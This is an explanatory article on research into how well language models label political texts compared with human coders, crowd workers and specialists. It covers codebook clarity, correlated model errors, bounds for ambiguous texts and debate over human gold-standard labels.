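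A model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. Suppose each coder labels 80% of the texts correctly and their errors are unrelated. Two coders then agree on 68% of the texts (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a labeller who made no errors would agree with each of them on 80%. A model that agrees with each coder on 68% of the texts is right about as often as they are, as long as its errors are unrelated to theirs.

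### Texts that divide people

Nakamura and colleagues next set aside one coder at a time, sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed, and measured how often the models gave the same label as the coder set aside.

| | Other two coders agreed | Other two coders disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable tasks | 89% | 66% |
| Less reliable tasks | 81% | 65% |

When the other two coders agreed, the third gave the same label about 93% of the time on the more reliable tasks and 84% on the others, calculated from the published counts. The models were therefore only a few points behind. When the other two disagreed, the third had to side with one of them because there were only two labels. The 66% and 65% are therefore the rates at which the models chose the majority label, compared with 50% for random guessing.

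The models also disagreed with one another mostly about the texts on which the human coders disagreed. Two models picked at random gave different labels to less than a tenth of the texts on which all three coders agreed, and to about a quarter of the rest.

The models tend to disagree with people on texts that also divide people, which suggests that weaknesses peculiar to models are not the only cause. The team therefore looks for the cause in the texts and the codebooks. One World Bank loan condition, for example, required a country to halve its fee for registering a business, but the codebook for fiscal policy mentions only taxes, spending and debt. In a laboratory election, a candidate promised voters "the best I can do" and added that anyone who offered more would have to sacrifice themselves, which they wouldn't. That could be an attack on the opponent or just a sales pitch.

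Of six general text features that the team tested, including rare words, negation and hedging, only length was clearly associated with disagreement between human coders. Whether a text is ambiguous probably depends on where it falls relative to the boundary of a particular category.

But people also disagree about texts that are merely difficult. Most people in Törnberg's study guessed the wrong party for the senator who tweeted about Down syndrome, although that question had a correct answer. Difficult texts would divide people and models much as ambiguous ones do. A better test is to change the codebook and see whether the disagreement shrinks.

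### A clearer codebook

One of the authors wrote a fuller codebook for one task, in which coders decide whether advice to American leaders during Cold War crises is mainly about the adversary's politics or about military matters. Many of the texts are about both. The new codebook has clearer definitions, rules for mixed cases and examples from the original article. All three coders and the 13 models then labelled the same 100 texts again.

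With the longer instructions, alpha among the human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed better with the human coders, and several reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse than with the shorter ones, as in other studies where small models had trouble with long codebooks.

Practice could explain part of the human improvement, since all three coders had seen the texts before and one of them had written the new rules. Nakamura and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment with crowd workers, randomly assigning ten to the old codebook and twelve to the new one to label 20 of the same texts. Alpha among the workers was 0.05 with the old codebook and 0.36 with the new one. The workers' agreement with the authors rose only from 60% to 66%, which could be due to chance.

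This is good evidence that an unclear codebook caused much of the disagreement on this task, though nobody has repeated the test on the other 13 tasks. But a rule can increase agreement without measuring the concept any better. For example, if the codebook told coders to answer no whenever they were unsure, alpha would probably rise, but the researcher would undercount the category.

### Crowd workers in 2026

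The experiment was part of a larger comparison with 165 American crowd workers, whom the team hired in June 2026 through CloudResearch Connect. Each worker labelled 20 texts from one study, ten on which the models had agreed most and ten on which they had agreed least. The survey blocked copying and pasting and included a hidden question that only a bot would see.

The workers' agreement with the authors averaged an alpha of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models, and the models agreed with the authors more than the workers did in 11 of the 14 studies. Both averages are low partly because the team deliberately included many contested texts. Gilardi and colleagues' 2023 result therefore holds with newer models and a better-screened crowd, even when no one's labels are treated as correct.

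For two of the studies, on climate security and fiscal policy, five specialists with PhDs labelled the same 20 texts per study. The table shows how often different pairs of labellers agreed.

| Pair | Texts on which models agreed most | Texts on which models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 93% | 60% |
| Two of the authors | 93% | 60% |
| An author and a model | 96% | 58% |
| An author and a crowd worker | 66% | 51% |
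| Two crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

The crowd workers often disagreed even about texts that the specialists found easy, so ambiguity can't be the main reason for their poor performance here. Inattention or unfamiliarity with the subject is more likely. Across all 14 studies, however, the crowd workers too disagreed more about the texts that the models disagreed about. Workers with more education or political knowledge did not do reliably better once the team controlled for the task.

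### Were the human coders good enough?

The study's main weakness is its human benchmark. The coders had no joint training, and the team had reconstructed the codebooks from the published articles with GPT-5.5's help, keeping each rule to about ten words. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that trained coders would probably agree with one another more. The difference between trained and untrained coders can be large, as it was with the codebook on European summits, so a model that matches untrained coders may not match trained ones.

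For three studies, the team compared its labels with those of the original coders. Its members disagreed with the original coders no more than with one another, though this is a modest standard, because in two of the three studies they disagreed with one another a lot. The specialists provide a stronger check, because even they often disagreed about the contested texts. But each study had only two or three specialists, and there were only 40 texts in all.

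The most useful check used three further datasets with fuller codebooks by other researchers. The team and the 13 models labelled 100 texts from each dataset.

| Task | Alpha among the original coders | Alpha among the three authors | Alpha between strong models and the original coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic or social policy in British manifestos | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Nostalgia in European manifestos | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 to 0.57 |
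| Type of political violence in Pakistan | One label per text | | 0.64 to 0.67 |

On the manifestos, the strong models agreed with the original coders about as well as those coders agreed with one another. On the Pakistan data, the authors' alpha with the original labels was 0.46, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 came much closer to those labels. The dataset is old enough that the models may have seen its labels in training, but the result also suggests they can use a 12-category codebook far better than the small models Halterman and Keith tested.

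These checks address the concern that the result depends on sparse, machine-drafted instructions. They don't fully address the concern about training, because even the original coders of the manifestos reached agreement scores of only 0.45 and 0.56. When experts agree this little on a task, a model can match them without being very accurate.

### Errors that agreement does not reveal

Suppose two parties each posted 500 tweets about Section 230, and half of each party's tweets oppose the law. Human coders mislabel 10% of the tweets at random, so two of them agree on 82%. A model also mislabels 10%, but all 100 of its errors are tweets by party B that it wrongly marks as opposing the law. It also agrees with each human coder on 82% of the tweets. On average, the human labels would put opposition to the law at 50% in both parties, while the model's labels would put it at 50% in party A and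 70% in party B.

Equal agreement therefore doesn't guarantee that human and model labels lead to the same conclusion. Nakamura and colleagues show that models and people disagree mostly about the same texts, which makes such an extreme case less likely. They did not test whether the models' remaining errors favored one party or country over another.

Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that every labeller makes. On the seven less reliable tasks, two models disagreed about roughly 15% of the texts and two people about 25% (calculated from the published averages). The models may apply a codebook more uniformly than three people who never discussed it. But they also learn from similar training texts and may have picked up the same wrong idea of a category. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that, without reference labels, agreement cannot show whether poor results on a category come from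 the codebook or from a blind spot in the models.

Nakamura and colleagues recommend that the researcher label a small random sample by hand, revise the codebook, and drop any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another. Several models then label more texts, and people read the ones on which the models differ. This is an efficient way to find unclear rules, because the models disagree on many of the texts that divide specialists. But people won't read a text to which all the models give the same wrong label unless it is in the random sample, so that sample has to be large enough to catch more than a few such errors.

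### Bounds for ambiguous texts

Some texts stay ambiguous however carefully the researcher revises the codebook. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting the range of results that these texts allow instead of forcing each one into a category. For the share of positive texts, the limits are:

lowest share = clear positives ÷ all texts

highest share = (clear positives + ambiguous texts) ÷ all texts

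If 100 of 1,000 texts are ambiguous and 300 of the clear ones are positive, the share of positive texts lies between 30% and 40%. Only a codebook that settles some of the ambiguous cases would narrow this range. Labelling more texts would not narrow it, because the range comes from ambiguity rather than sampling error.

Researchers can't read a million texts to decide which are ambiguous, so the method makes a rough estimate from how often models disagree and corrects it with a random sample that people read, much as design-based supervised learning corrects labels. Suppose the models disagree about 8% of the collection. In the sample, people find that 6% of the texts are ambiguous although the models agreed, and 2% are clear although the models disagreed. The estimated share of ambiguous texts is 8 + 6 − 2 = 12%, so the range is 12 percentage points wide.

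The team tried this on the UN speeches. The original article had found that the permanent members of the Security Council were more likely than other states to present climate change as a security issue, and small island states less likely. The three researchers read 200 randomly chosen passages with a revised codebook and judged 24 of them ambiguous. Seven open models labelled all 4,525 passages. Both the uncorrected model labels and design-based supervised learning gave fairly precise estimates. The bounds were much wider, and different defensible readings of the ambiguous passages could reverse the sign of an estimated effect.

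That is a useful warning, but the bounds can exaggerate the uncertainty in a comparison between groups. Suppose 55% of party A's tweets clearly oppose a law, 45% of party B's do, and another 10% of each party's tweets are ambiguous. The difference could be anything from 0 to 20 points, but it is 0 only if the researcher counts every ambiguous tweet by party B as opposing the law and none by party A. Reading the codebook strictly for both parties, or loosely for both, gives a difference of 10 points. Wide bounds therefore show that a result could depend on how the ambiguous texts are coded, but they don't show that a consistent reading of the codebook would overturn it.

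People still have to decide which texts are ambiguous, and they can disagree about that too. In the UN example, one author made the final decision on the disputed passages. The team advises treating a text as ambiguous whenever another label is defensible, because wrongly treating a text as ambiguous only makes the range wider than necessary.

### When humans are no longer the gold standard

If human labels are just one reading among several, a researcher might use a better model's labels as the reference. In *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, a talk about cheaper and older models, Bisbee and Spirling (2025) ask for a gold-standard sample in every project but accept one labeled by the newest LLM instead of by people.

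Bisbee and Spirling are mainly concerned with studies that use a text label to explain something else, for example to test whether parties with populist manifestos win more votes. Labelling errors usually shrink the estimated effect, and they expect these errors to overturn a conclusion only rarely. They correct the estimate using the rates of false positives and false negatives in the gold-standard sample. When 14 OpenAI models did Törnberg's party-guessing task in 11 countries, the errors were nearly unrelated to party and the correction worked well in simulations. On social media posts that people had rated for offensiveness, three GPT models missed 34% to 42% of the offensive posts and wrongly marked about 15% of the others. They warn that the correction can fail or make the effect look too large in such cases.

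This is more optimistic than Baumann and colleagues' results from published datasets, where even the best models' labels often led to different conclusions than human labels did. Using the newest LLM as the reference also has a weakness, because models often make the same mistakes. If one of the five best LLM setups had supplied the reference labels for the incivility data, the other four would have looked correct on every tweet that all five mislabelled.

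Nakamura and colleagues cite Bisbee and Spirling's later working paper, *What to do when humans are no longer the gold standard* (February 2026), among works that question whether human labels are free of error. They also group it with methods that test how far a conclusion depends on non-random errors. *AI and Research Methods*, a survey of LLMs in political science, similarly argues that human gold standards have become less secure, and that this makes it more important to check whether a label measures the intended concept and whether the results are robust.

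Other researchers still defend human reference labels. Pangakis and Wolken quote Törnberg's view that human coding is not an "unquestioned gold standard" and reply that good results on a few tasks may not carry over to others. They add that a model's errors are likely to be correlated. One model can repeat the same misunderstanding of a codebook across a whole collection, whereas student coders may each misunderstand it differently. Gu, Li and colleagues compared people, AI and the two together on annotating news events. They concluded in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* that LLMs are good assistants but not good independent annotators.

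Halterman and Keith consider only tasks in which a complete codebook would give every text one correct label, and set aside tasks that are truly ambiguous. Like Nakamura and colleagues, they want researchers to fix the codebook before blaming the labeller. The two groups differ mainly about the texts that remain in dispute afterwards. Assuming that a correct label exists is reasonable for a category such as "a protest has at least three participants", but much harder to defend for emotive rhetoric.

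Hansen (2026), in a Federal Reserve paper, tries to validate labels without human benchmarks. An LLM reconstructs a passage from its labels, and the researcher checks whether the result keeps the meaning of the original. Using this method on news articles, Hansen found cases where LLMs had captured economic meaning that human evaluators missed. But a label can carry a lot of information about a text without following the researcher's definition. If a model labels a clash between a crowd and the police as a riot, that label may help reconstruct the report even though it is wrong under the Pakistan codebook.
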